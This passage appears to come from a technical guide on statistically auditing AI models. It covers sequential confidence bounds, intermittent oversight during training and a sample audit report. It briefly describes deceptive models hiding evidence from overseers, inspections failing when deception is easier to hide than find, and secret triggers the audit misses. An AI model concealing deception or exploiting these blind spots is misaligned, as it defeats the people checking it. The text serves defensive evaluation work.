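Statisticians call such a stake an e-process. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses the same theory for audits in which earlier results determine what the auditor tests next.

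Another option is a confidence sequence, which *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) defines as a series of confidence sets that stays valid at every stopping time. Some versions are much too loose for rare failures. The formula in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a margin of about 1.3 percentage points after 20,000 checks, which is more than 80 times the ordinary clean-sample limit.

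### Checking during training

A developer can check the fast model before training is finished. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a form of iterated amplification with "intermittent oversight", in which the amplified system inspects the fast model whenever the target it imitates changes. The amplified system looks for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour, using adversarial attacks and tools for examining the model's internals.

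The inspections have to be frequent because a model that has become deceptive may start hiding the evidence. The overseer is always at least as strong as the targets the model trained on, but the model may become stronger than those targets by compressing what they do. Even an overseer stronger than the model may fail if deception is easier to hide than to find. Hubinger suggests checking for a simpler property that would rule out deception, such as the model choosing its answers to match a fixed standard rather than for their consequences.

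Early checks also limit the damage when failures multiply between rounds. If the failure rate starts at 1 in 10,000 and grows tenfold each round, as in the earlier example with ten calls per answer, a random check of 1,000 questions has a 10% chance of finding a failure at the start, 63% after one round, and almost 100% after two. The developer should keep the old models and their training data so it can restart training from before the problem began.

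If only the final model will go into service, the earlier checks don't need formal limits. Over ten rounds, the developer could use 1,000 reference answers on each of the first nine models, mostly for search, and 21,000 on the last. The developer can allow the full 5% chance of error on the final sample, provided they don't retrain and try again if the model fails.

Relaxed adversarial training puts the overseer's estimate of the risk into the training objective. This corrects the model sooner, but the estimate can then no longer serve as an independent test. Repeatedly patching a model until it passes an inspection has the same effect to a lesser degree. A developer who finds a potentially catastrophic failure may be wiser to treat it as a near miss and change the training method.

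### Reporting the result

Readers need to know which questions the limit covers. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) requires each test case to be as likely in the test as in real operation. If the match is imperfect, a theorem by Wang and colleagues shows that the limit rises by at most r, the largest difference between the probabilities that the sampled and real distributions give to any set of questions. A difference of 0.1 percentage points can therefore add 10 in 10,000. The checker can't get r from the sample and has to justify it separately.

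The report also needs the detection rate. As *calibrating alignment evals* points out, a 97% pass rate means something very different if the test catches 60% of problems than if it catches 99%.

Suppose the developer plans limits for up to ten versions of the transit model, and version 3 passes. Its 0.5% chance of error is split evenly between the uniform sample and the measurement of the detection rate, so each gets 0.25%. If the process catches all 300 planted failures, which require 300 extra reference answers, the detection rate is at least 98%. With that rate, 20,000 clean checks give a limit of about 3.1 in 10,000. The report could read as follows.

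| Item | Wording |
|---|---|
| Population | Planners' questions to version 3 during its September 2026 trial, including repeated questions. |
| Failure | A verdict for the worse design, or approval of an unsafe tunnel. Cost errors that leave the verdict unchanged do not count. |
| Sample | 20,000 stored answers, drawn independently and uniformly at random. The slow reference disagreed with 203, and reviewers confirmed no failures. |
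| Detection rate | At least 98%, based on 300 planted failures. The rate for natural failures may be lower. |
| Limit | At most 3.1 failures per 10,000 answers, if the process detects natural failures as well as planted ones. The chance that any of the ten planned limits is wrong is at most 5%. |
| Weighted checks | 6,000 answers from the 1% with the highest risk scores, with no confirmed failures. The limit does not use these checks. |
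| Search effort | Three people searched for 60 hours without access to the model's weights. They screened 400,000 questions and sent 4,000 to the slow reference, with no confirmed failures. In a separate test, they found 18 of 20 planted flaws. |
| Not covered | Errors that the fast model shares with the slow reference, triggers absent from the September questions, secret trigger strings, changes in what planners ask, and later versions of the model. |
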